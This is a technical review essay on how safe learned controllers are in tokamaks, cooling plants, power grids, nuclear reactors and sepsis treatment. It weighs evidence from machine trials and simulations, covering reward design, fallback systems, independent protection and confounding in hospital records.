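Tearing modes are harder to simulate than plasma shape. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore trained their policy on a model learned from past DIII-D data. The model predicts the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of a tearing mode a short time ahead. The policy adjusted the plasma's shape and the heating power from neutral beams (beams of fast atoms fired into the plasma). Its reward rose with pressure as long as the predicted likelihood stayed below a chosen threshold. Above the threshold, the policy received a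 penalty instead, whatever the pressure.

On the machine, the controller kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below the threshold while the plasma stayed in a high-performance state, under conditions that usually favour tearing. But the threshold applies only to the prediction, so if the model underestimates the risk in an unfamiliar plasma, the policy will raise the pressure and the reward will not penalise it.

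*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a later DIII-D controller that combines a learned predictor with a hand-written response. When the predicted probability of a tearing mode passes 10%, one microwave source turns to heat the region where the mode would form. At 20% a second source does the same, and so on. An engineer can read this rule and work out what it will do for any prediction, which is not possible with the policy of Seo and colleagues. Both controllers depend equally on the predictor being right.

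### Controlling DIII-D from raw magnetic signals

The usual shape controller on DIII-D reconstructs the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements 4,000 times a second and corrects shape errors with PID loops. A separate loop controls the vertical position 20,000 times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies that skip the reconstruction and turn raw sensor signals into commands for 18 coils. Training one policy took less than a day on 512 processor threads.

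The reward measured only how closely the plasma's edge, centre and *X-point* (where field lines cross at the edge) matched the target. A training run ended if the plasma was more than 16 cm off. The reward had no separate term for the distance to the wall. In one of the first machine tests, the plasma received more heating than in the reference shot used for training, and the policy produced 15% less total coil current than the reference. The policy kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall.

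The team gave the policy more control in stages, testing it at the end of shots whose main experiments were over. In the first shot, the policy controlled the plasma for half a second with the conventional vertical loop still running. In the next, it had three seconds, longer than any training run, and the operators switched the vertical loop off during the shot. Control quality did not change for the rest of the shot. This is good evidence that the policy could stabilise that plasma alone, but it comes from only one shot.

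The team changed how it simulated pressure for the second round of experiments. In the original training, the plasma cooled during every run, so the policies mostly saw low pressure, and on the machine their errors grew as pressure rose. The new training chose a random scale for the temperature and density profiles in each run and held them fixed. In the cases tested, the new policies' errors did not grow with pressure. Across 11 shots with the same target, one new policy's average error in the plasma's edge was mostly below 1.2 cm. The X-point was typically off by about 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues computed these figures from the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's time in control, to exclude transients. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a plasma is most likely to hit something during those transients.

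### Vertical position on EXL-50U

The policy on EXL-50U has a much narrower job. It takes the plasma's vertical displacement $Z$ and sets the voltage on one control coil circuit, within a cap of 180 volts in either direction. Its reward at each step is the reduction in displacement,

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|,$$

and a training run ends early if the displacement reaches 5 cm. Without discounting, these rewards add up to $|Z_0| - |Z_T|$, which depends only on where the plasma starts and finishes. A plasma that swings out by 4 cm and comes back earns as much as one that never moves. Discounting makes the swing cost something, but not much if $\gamma$ is close to 1. So this reward is a good way to teach a policy to return to the centre and a weak way to teach it to avoid excursions.

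Xing and colleagues report stable control during a preset window in each of more than ten shots. For seven of these shots, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the machine's PID controller with the first 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both controllers kept the average error at about 1–5 mm in most shots, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. PID always ran first, so changes in the plasma between the two windows may explain part of the difference.

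In the one shot shown in detail, control became visibly worse about 100 milliseconds after the policy took over, when the plasma current began to ramp down. The plasma then no longer behaved like the model used in training. This is a serious weakness because a machine also has to ramp down the current in an emergency. The experiments also don't show that the policy reduces disruptions, which was the motivation for the work. Showing that would require comparing disruption rates over many whole shots.

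In simulations of a plasma reconstructed from a shot the policy hadn't trained on, the policy's time-weighted tracking error was about twice that of PID. Adding an integral term, as in PID, reduced the error to less than half of PID's.

### Planning ramp-downs for TCV

In the TCV ramp-down experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design trajectories in advance (schedules for the plasma current, the height and width of the plasma, and the beam heating). They programmed these by hand into TCV's ordinary control system, which followed them, so the learned policy never controlled the plasma in real time.

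Training the controller required a fast simulator of the ramp-down, a phase that physics codes handle badly. The simulator combines simple equations for energy and particle balance with small neural networks that correct them. It was fitted to 311 past pulses. Only five of these came from the high-performance plasmas of interest, and all five had incomplete ramp-downs. It can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor. The controller was rewarded for quickly reaching a plasma current of 40,000 amperes and low stored energy while staying within limits on density, pressure, safety factor and vertical growth rate. Its training included many random variations of the plasma and the hardware.

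With the original ramp-down, these plasmas had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes. The team ran nine shots, using two of them to fix an old software fault. One of the early trajectories ended in a vertical displacement event. The predicted growth rate of the instability was tolerable if the control system followed the plan exactly, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased it tenfold. The researchers added random gap errors to the training, and the next designs kept the plasma nearer the outer wall, which has a stabilising effect. A later shot had similar gap errors with almost no change in stability.

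The last five shots all ended at low current and stored energy. Two of them started from 170,000 amperes, 20% higher than before and a case for which the model had no ramp-down data. In one of these, the beam heating failed and a tearing mode was present, neither of which the model included, but the plasma still came down without disrupting. The improvement in stored energy at the end of the shot was statistically significant, and so was the improvement in current if the two debugging shots are left out. The researchers urge caution because nine shots are few and the condition of a tokamak drifts over time. They also say that the trajectories were simple enough that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones, in which case the improvement came mostly from the simulator rather than from reinforcement learning.

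### Results from simulation alone

Lists of achievements in this field often mix experiments on real machines with simulations. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists EXL-50U among the devices where reinforcement learning has controlled the magnetic field, but one of the two papers it cites for this has "simulation environment" in its title.

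Their own study is also a simulation, of the ramp-up on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. A single policy takes a small round plasma leaning on the inner wall and must grow it, raise its current and density, and detach it from the wall. The plasma's edge then passes through X-points, and its exhaust flows to a region called the divertor. Tests covered 1,024 target scenarios:

| Target current | Divertor formed | Stayed diverted for at least 0.5 s | Stayed diverted to the end (1.2 s) |
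|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–250,000 A | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250,000–300,000 A | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300,000–350,000 A | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues conclude that the policy can reliably reach every target below 300,000 amperes. It did reliably form the divertor in that range, but about a quarter of those runs lost the divertor or ended before the 1.2 seconds were up. A conventional controller kept the plasma vertically stable throughout, so the policy did not have to handle the most dangerous instability. The researchers suspect that many of the high-current targets are impossible without extra heating. They say the policy is good enough for designing scenarios but not for direct use in real-time control.

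*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) presents RL4F, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon University that tests what policies can learn from records alone. According to a Chinese news account, 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), the researchers trained an ensemble of 25 neural networks on about 18,000 DIII-D shots to predict how the plasma responds to heating and gas. They compared 12 learning methods on six tasks, such as following a target for density or rotation. The best method reduced the error by about 20–55% compared with imitation of past operators, but no method was best on every task. RAMBO, for example, came first for rotation and for pressure relative to the magnetic field, but its error for temperature was more than three times that of the best method.

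The ensemble also generated the training data. The researchers started from real plasma states and replayed real actuator commands, but used the ensemble to predict what happened next. They then tested the policies on the same ensemble. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing algorithms under equal conditions, but an error in the ensemble affects both the training data and the test, so the scores can't reveal it. The reward measures only tracking error, so the scores also don't show how close a policy came to a disruption.

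### Limits and supervision in place of proof

None of these works proves that the plasma stays in a safe set or bounds the probability that it leaves one. Degrave and colleagues list an analysis of robustness as future work. The goal in the TCV ramp-down study is to avoid instability limits "with high probability", but that probability refers to the random variations inside the study's learned model. The table shows what the teams relied on instead.

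| Work | Evidence | What the learned part decided | What reduced the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | TCV | Voltages for 19 coils | Conventional start-up, penalties in training, a machine that tolerates disruptions |
| Seo and colleagues | DIII-D | Beam power and plasma shape | A threshold in the reward, limits in the control system |
| Subbotin and colleagues | DIII-D | Commands for 18 coils | Tests in stages at the end of shots, a conventional vertical loop in reserve |
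| Xing and colleagues | EXL-50U | Voltage for vertical control | A voltage cap, a short window, the usual controller outside it |
| Wang and colleagues, TCV | TCV | A schedule fixed before the shot | Programming by hand, conventional feedback |
| Wang and colleagues, SPARC | Simulation | A ramp-down policy or schedule | No machine at risk |
| Adishchev and colleagues | Simulation | Coil currents and fuelling | No machine at risk |
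| RL4F | Learned model | Heating and gas | No machine at risk |

The most explicit set of protections is in PACMAN, the framework that Rothstein and colleagues built to run machine-learning controllers on DIII-D. Nine experiments have used it, including tests of the tearing-mode policy and of another learned policy that sets beam and microwave heating. PACMAN processes data in four stages: inputs, predictive models, controllers and outputs. The input stage checks whether the reconstruction of the plasma's shape has converged, whether temperatures are above zero, and whether any measurement is too old. If an essential input fails, the models and controllers that need it don't run, and they send no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators. Finally, it restricts each command to a fixed range, including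 those for beam power, gas valve voltage and microwave mirror angles. Lower layers of the DIII-D control system also have many such limits.

These checks stop a large class of software and sensor faults but miss plausible errors. For example, a temperature reading of half the true value passes because it is still above zero. The final limits apply to the actuators, not the plasma, so a beam power well within its range can still be too high for a plasma close to a tearing mode. PACMAN limits actions but does not make any set of plasma states invariant, which would require a filter that predicts how each action will change the plasma.

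Rothstein and colleagues admit that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a bad one. If the temperature measurement fails while the predicted probability of tearing is rising, the tearing controller stops, the microwave mirrors get no new target, and the tearing mode can grow. PACMAN's rule for conflicting requests has a similar problem. If one controller requests less beam power to protect the plasma and another requests more to raise performance, PACMAN discards both requests. Giving protective requests priority would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide in advance which requests count as protective.

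Whether sending no command is acceptable depends on what else is controlling the plasma. PACMAN runs on cycles of milliseconds and does not handle vertical displacement events, which can develop faster than that. If other loops are holding the plasma's position and shape, a missed heating command may only spoil the experiment, but if the policy itself stabilises the plasma, as on TCV, a few milliseconds without commands could lose the plasma. Sending nothing is an adequate fallback only if the plant stays harmless without a command, and nobody has shown this for PACMAN in general. Rothstein and colleagues suggest a designated ramp-down as a future default, which is better, provided that it works from the state in which the fault occurs.

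Subbotin and colleagues propose a different boundary: the ranges of plasma conditions used in training, within which a policy should work. A power plant could treat everything outside those ranges as a failure and trigger machine protection. I think this is sensible in principle but difficult to apply, because they also note that measurements of temperature and similar properties are rarely available in real time, so the plant may not be able to tell that it has left the range.

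### A library of trajectories checked in advance

In their SPARC study, Wang and colleagues argue that machines like SPARC should not start with a learned policy in control, because moving such a policy to a real machine usually takes trial and error, and each error could be a costly disruption. They would instead use the policy in simulation to generate a library of ramp-down trajectories for different plasma conditions. Their policy takes the safety limits as inputs, so when operators learn that a limit was wrong, they can generate a new library within seconds, without retraining. Engineers would test the trajectories in a more detailed simulator before programming them into the machine.

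A trajectory is much easier to verify than a policy because it is a fixed list of settings, whereas a policy has to be safe for every combination of measurements it might receive, including unforeseen ones. An engineer can plot the trajectory, compare it with the hardware limits, simulate it under thousands of conditions, and reject it without understanding the network that produced it. The researchers found the violations of strict limits in the SPARC study this way, before any machine was involved. The TCV experiments are the best evidence that the approach works on hardware.

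They also show what offline checking misses. The trajectory that ended in a vertical displacement event had passed in simulation because the simulation left out errors in following the trajectory. Offline checks are limited by the simulator and the list of faults they use. The SPARC check was also less independent than it looks, because the fast model used in training had learned from RAPTOR, the more detailed simulator on which the researchers then tested the policy. That test can expose mistakes in the fast model but not in RAPTOR.

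A library of trajectories also grows quickly, since five plasma properties with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, before counting hardware faults. Choosing a trajectory during the shot is itself a control decision that needs checking, and it relies on measurements that may be wrong. A fixed trajectory can't respond if the plasma changes after that choice, as when the beams failed on TCV.

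I would still prefer a library of trajectories to a learned real-time policy for the first ramp-downs on a machine where one disruption could cause months of delay, because engineers can examine the library before the machine is at risk. The library cannot replace magnetic control, because nobody can know before the shot which way the plasma will drift. Every trajectory depends on a feedback controller to hold the plasma during the shot, and that controller needs its own evidence of safety.

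## How are learned controllers used in power grids, cooling plants and nuclear reactors?

Learned controllers have run cooling equipment in working data centres and commercial buildings for months at a time, while recent research on power grids and nuclear reactors has mostly been done in simulation. Cooling plants change slowly, engineers know most of their limits, and a conventional controller can take over at any moment. These advantages explain part of the difference, but a reactor that adjusts its output to demand also has them.

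### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators could apply or ignore. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system saved around 40% of cooling energy. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so the companies let a later version control the equipment directly.

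*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The program discards actions with uncertain predictions, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the operators' constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its usual rules. A violation of the constraints also triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state.

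Savings relative to past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The team had restricted the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system violated a constraint or an operator took over, so their account shows how the protections were designed but not how well they worked.

It is also debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source that shows more than predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) say in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm is similar to Google's. The label matters little for safety, because either kind of controller can choose a harmful action if its predictions are wrong.

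A separate Google project used predictive control on the server floor. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, learned a simple linear model of the floor from a few hours of random experiments on the real equipment. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed or valve setting $u$ took a random step $v$ of at most $\Delta$ in either direction, within a range that past data suggested was safe:

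$$u_{t+1} = \max\left(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v_t)\right), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

This rule constrains the actuators, not the state of the plant, as do PACMAN's command limits on DIII-D. Under similar conditions, a controller based on three hours of these experiments cost 3–11% less to run than one based on a week of records from the existing PID controllers. According to Lazic and colleagues, the PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings.

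### Trials on commercial chillers

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, to test their policy on two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The policy chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. Most were targets for conventional controllers, which still operated the machinery.

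The policy had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. It first generated about 100,000 candidate actions within the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, an action survived only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread and $\alpha$ was 1. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.5°F, for example, a spread of 0.3 passes and a spread of 0.7 doesn't. The policy could guarantee the action limits, but it met the measurement limits only when the predictions were good enough. Ten networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer.

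Several protections were outside the learned part of the controller. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The building-management system checked each action and could change it. The policy took control only after an operator flipped a switch, and either company could end its control at any time. Its control also ended automatically if it exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to restore it.

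Each trial lasted three months, with the policy and Trane's rules mostly controlling the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and load. The policy used about 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the commercial complex. It violated measurement limits at a rate comparable to that of the rules, which supports a claim of similar safety. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers later relaxed those limits.

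During the preparation, the engineers found that networks trained on data from Trane's rules often predicted well without using the actions, because the rules had rarely varied some settings. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this, so the engineers had to write tests that changed one action, such as the number of chillers at low load, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They eventually trained only on data from the policy's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rules.

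The policy also learned to compensate for inaccurate sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. The policy set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the main sensor. This was efficient and within the limit, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting could produce water at 47°F until the networks, which retrained daily, had adjusted.

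### Offline learning in a production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had no simulator and were not allowed to experiment freely, so they trained the policy in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* on 15–20 months of records from two server rooms in China. They penalised the policy for departing from logged actions because the records covered only a narrow range. They also trained one model to predict changes in the room and another to run those changes backwards, and penalised actions on which the two disagreed.

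The data centre's operator first let the policy control the fans and valves of 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, while PID controllers ran the rest. It later extended this to 6 units and then to all 11. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25°C limit in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. The ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy fell by 14–21%. The absolute saving was a modest 4–5 kilowatts, because the units in one room used about 25 kilowatts, against 550 for the servers.

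The training reward included a penalty based on the temperature limit. At run time, the system averaged each action with the previous four, which prevents abrupt commands but also delays the response to a sudden rise in heat. On a small test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, two other learned methods broke the limit during six-hour runs. One was conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm designed to avoid overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. The success in the production rooms is therefore evidence for one policy and its staged introduction, not for offline learning in general.

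### Smaller field trials

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a heat pump in a house. Compared with a constant temperature setting, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the energy (95% confidence interval 2.6–38.3%) and predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4–30.9%), so it is unclear from this trial which was better. They estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering effort in another house, but they found it difficult to start the learned controller safely.

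*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a policy that outperformed conventional rules over 90 simulated days but did worse than them on the real plant. In simulation, its operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rules. In a three-day run on the plant, it was 8.6 against 8.3. The study measures security of supply in kelvin, where lower is better. The policy's value rose from 0.9 in simulation to 3.5 on the plant, while the rules' value was 1.1 in both. Three days are too few to settle the cost comparison, but the threefold difference in security of supply on the plant is concerning. The policy did not transfer fully even though the simulator had been calibrated to the plant.

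### How a grid fails

A power grid has to keep voltage and frequency close to their nominal values. Voltage is a local quantity, which engineers often express as a fraction of its nominal value, with 0.95 to 1.05 as a common permitted range. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage can damage equipment. Frequency is shared by the whole connected grid and falls when demand exceeds generation. Just after such an imbalance, it changes at a rate of roughly

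$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx \frac{f_0}{2H} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{load}}}{S},$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $S$ is the capacity of the running generators and $H$ measures the energy stored in their rotation, in seconds.

Suppose three identical lines each carry 80 megawatts (MW) into a region and can carry at most 100 MW. If a policy disconnects one line, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Protective equipment then disconnects one of the overloaded lines, and the last line, now carrying 240 MW, trips as well. If the region's generators have a capacity of 4,800 MW and the inertia constant $H$ is 4 seconds, losing that 240 MW makes the frequency of a 50-hertz grid fall by about 0.3 hertz per second, or half a hertz in under two seconds, until other equipment responds. A person or a policy that acts every few minutes cannot undo the original mistake in time.

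Switching can also relieve congestion by redirecting power away from overloaded lines, but there are many ways to switch. A substation with two busbars (conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect) and six connections has 32 arrangements, so ten such substations have about $10^{15}$ combined arrangements. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) notes that a switch in one place can also cause problems elsewhere or limit later choices.

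### Grid studies in simulation

That study tests policies on a grid with 14 buses, or connection points, and measures how long they keep it running. A national transmission grid can have thousands of buses. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes an earlier method that leaves the grid alone until conditions become hazardous. This avoids needless switching, but the policy then acts only when the grid has the least room for error.

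*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a large language model to improve the examples from which a switching policy learns. The share of voltage violations stayed below 0.5% with the policy, compared with 1.5% to 4.3%, depending on the month, without any intervention. The reduction is large, but it is measured against doing nothing, whereas a real grid already has operators and automatic voltage control.

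The voltage-control task in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulation benchmark, includes droop control, a conventional rule that adjusts equipment in proportion to the voltage error, and a learning method with an explicit safety constraint. The table gives the average number of time steps with a violation per run.

| Method | Tighter voltage limits | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 | 0.93 |
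| Droop control | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | 7.94 | 0.83 |

Surprisingly, the constrained method was the worst of the three controllers. A likely reason is that the constraint gave the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. Under ordinary conditions the grid had no violations even without control, and training conditions may have been similar. The benchmark never produced a voltage above the nominal value, even with twice as much solar power, so the results don't show how the controllers handle overvoltage.

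Most of the learned switching methods that *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reviews address the steady state, which is the power flow after a disturbance has settled. A steady-state calculation can show that a new grid arrangement would be acceptable, but not that the grid would survive the seconds after the switch. Training on a live network would add another risk. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) points out that exploration during training can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe.

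### Controlling a reactor's power

Many nuclear plants were designed to run at constant output. As wind and solar power grow, some have to *load-follow*, or adjust their output to demand. *Dynamic Modeling and Load-Following Control of Small Modular Reactors* (2026) uses three conventional feedback loops for this. A steam valve controls turbine power, a pump controls steam pressure, and control rods, which absorb neutrons, regulate coolant temperature.

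The delayed effect of xenon makes load-following harder. Fission produces iodine, which decays into xenon, a strong absorber of neutrons. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) models the amounts of iodine $I$ and xenon $X$ at power $P$ as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = N\gamma_I P - \lambda_I I, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = N\gamma_X P + \lambda_I I - (\lambda_X + \sigma_X N P)X.$$

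Here $N$ is a scaling constant, the $\gamma$ terms are production rates, the $\lambda$ terms are decay rates, and $\sigma_X$ describes how readily xenon absorbs neutrons. When power drops, neutrons immediately destroy less xenon, but the iodine already in the core keeps producing it for hours. The xenon level therefore rises, which lowers the power further. Operators compensate by moving the rods or by changing the concentration of boron, another neutron absorber, in the coolant.

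The study trains a network to imitate a predictive controller on a simplified model of a pressurised-water reactor, with demand known 30 minutes ahead. The network's output represents a human operator's changes to the boron. Imitation is meant to save time, because the predictive controller must solve a large optimisation problem at every step. That problem includes the safety limits, but a network that only approximates the controller's answers can slightly violate them. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), which also studies this kind of imitation, stresses that the outputs must strictly respect the limits inside the core.

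Reinforcement learning has a smaller record in nuclear reactors. According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), several studies of load-following and very small reactors report that it gives better tracking than PID controllers with fixed gains do. This is a fairly weak comparison because engineers can also adjust PID gains to the operating conditions. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a learned policy chooses power targets for a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt, and a separate component checks each target against the constraints before it reaches the plant.

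### Separating control from protection

That check is still part of the control system. A nuclear plant also has a *protection system*, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as neutron power or coolant pressure crosses a set limit. In many designs it cuts the power to the magnets that hold the control rods, so the rods fall into the core. It does this regardless of why the limit was crossed, or whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network was in control.

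Like any fallback, the protection system can't rely on a part that may have failed along with the controller, so designers give it several measurement channels of its own. With four channels and a rule that any two can trigger a shutdown, the system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each fails on 1% of demands, independently of the others, the probability is

$$4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

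A shared design error or power supply would break the independence assumption and could make the true figure much higher.

When the protection system is separate from the learned controller, nobody has to prove the controller perfect before relying on the protection system. The controller's quality still matters, because a controller that often relies on a safety function weakens the protection that function provides. Each reactor shutdown also takes a power station off the grid, and xenon build-up can delay the restart by many hours. Cooling plants have a weaker form of this separation. In the chiller trials, the building-management system could override the learned policy, but it was also the plant's ordinary controller.

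### Why cooling reached real operation first

The table compares these plants with the research tokamaks on which learned controllers have run. The entries are approximate.

| Plant | Slow dynamics? | Known limits? | Trusted fallback? | Can it tolerate a failed trial? | Learned control so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Yes, minutes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Months of real operation |
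| Grid switching | Until a cascade starts | Yes | Operators, if there is time | No | Mainly simulation |
| Reactor load-following | Hours for xenon, much faster for neutron power | Yes | Yes, plus separate protection | Only at high cost | Mainly simulation |
| Research tokamak | No | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Short experiments |

A plant's tolerance of failure predicts whether learned controllers have been tested on it better than slow dynamics, known limits and a fallback do. Nuclear reactors have most of those three advantages, yet work on them has stayed largely in simulation, while tokamaks have few of them and have hosted real experiments. A chiller can slightly exceed a temperature limit without hurting anyone, and a research tokamak can usually survive losing its plasma, so their operators can find out what a policy does by running it. Slow dynamics and a good fallback then help keep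 the trial inexpensive and allow it to be extended from hours to months.

Learned controllers can remain rare even where failures are tolerable. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes real deployments in buildings as few, even after a decade of simulation results. It lists the cost of modelling each building and the lack of standard evaluation among the open problems. The chiller trials needed new lists of limits, which facility managers had never had to write down so precisely.

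A reactor could cautiously follow the early Google system, with a program recommending changes and a person deciding whether to make them. This would produce evidence from a real plant before the program had any authority over it. But an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation provides little protection, so the independent shutdown system would still have to be able to stop the reactor if the operator accepted a bad one.

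## Can a safe treatment policy be learned from hospital records?

Researchers have used hospital records to learn treatment policies that score better than clinicians in retrospective estimates, but they have not shown from those records that any of these policies is safe. The estimates depend on assumptions about why clinicians chose each treatment, which the records can't confirm. A program for treating critically ill patients has to learn from doses that clinicians chose for their own reasons, whereas engineers could vary a chiller's settings to see what happened.

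### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Researchers have studied this problem most in sepsis. A septic patient's blood pressure can fall so low that the organs fail. Clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can also damage the organs. Clinicians choose doses repeatedly over several days, and often don't learn until long afterwards whether the patient will survive.

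Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe the usual way to turn this into a reinforcement learning problem. They summarised 47 features of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a research database, every four hours. They divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, which gave 25 combinations. One level meant no treatment, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses clinicians gave. The reward was zero until the last step, when it was positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

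The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician of 2018. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues claimed that the estimated value of its treatments was on average reliably higher than that of clinicians' treatments. They also claimed that, in a large group of patients from outside the training data, mortality was lowest when clinicians' doses matched the AI Clinician's. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave.

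In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that the work's four-hour steps were too coarse for a condition that can change in minutes, and that its evaluation method could make a policy of giving no drugs look better than clinicians' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes.

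The reply also reports a check on the model behind the policy. The model sorts patients into 750 states and estimates how each treatment moves them between states. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But the model had learned from patients whom clinicians treated in the usual way, so this agreement is only weak evidence of what would happen under a different policy. A computer proof about such a model would have the same limit, since it would apply to the 750 states and not the patients.

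### Why the sickest patients make treatment look harmful

The finding about matching doses could be due to a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Clinicians often have a reason for giving an unusual dose, such as a patient who isn't responding. Patients who received unusual doses may therefore die more often even if the dose made no difference.

Suppose that a hospital treats 1,000 patients and that a drug lowers mortality for everyone, but clinicians give it mainly to severe cases:

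| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 4 of 50 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| 500 severe cases | 180 of 450 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All | 184 of 500 (37%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet overall, treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones. A program trained on these records without data on severity of illness would learn to withhold the drug. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that the same omission in sepsis could lead researchers to conclude that "never treating" is a good policy.

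The remedy is to include severity in the state, so that the program compares patients who are similarly ill. This works only for information in the records. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) therefore advises readers to check whether the program has every variable that influenced the clinicians' decisions. No statistical test can establish this, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing.

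When a patient is dying, the family and clinicians may decide to stop life-prolonging treatment and keep the patient comfortable, so the vasopressor dose falls. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records don't label such decisions, and that the share of deceased intensive-care patients from whom clinicians withdrew treatment ranges from 0% to 84% across studies. An imitation program could learn to reduce the drug as a patient gets worse. A program that maximises survival could instead treat the lower dose as the cause of death and keep other patients on the drug for too long.

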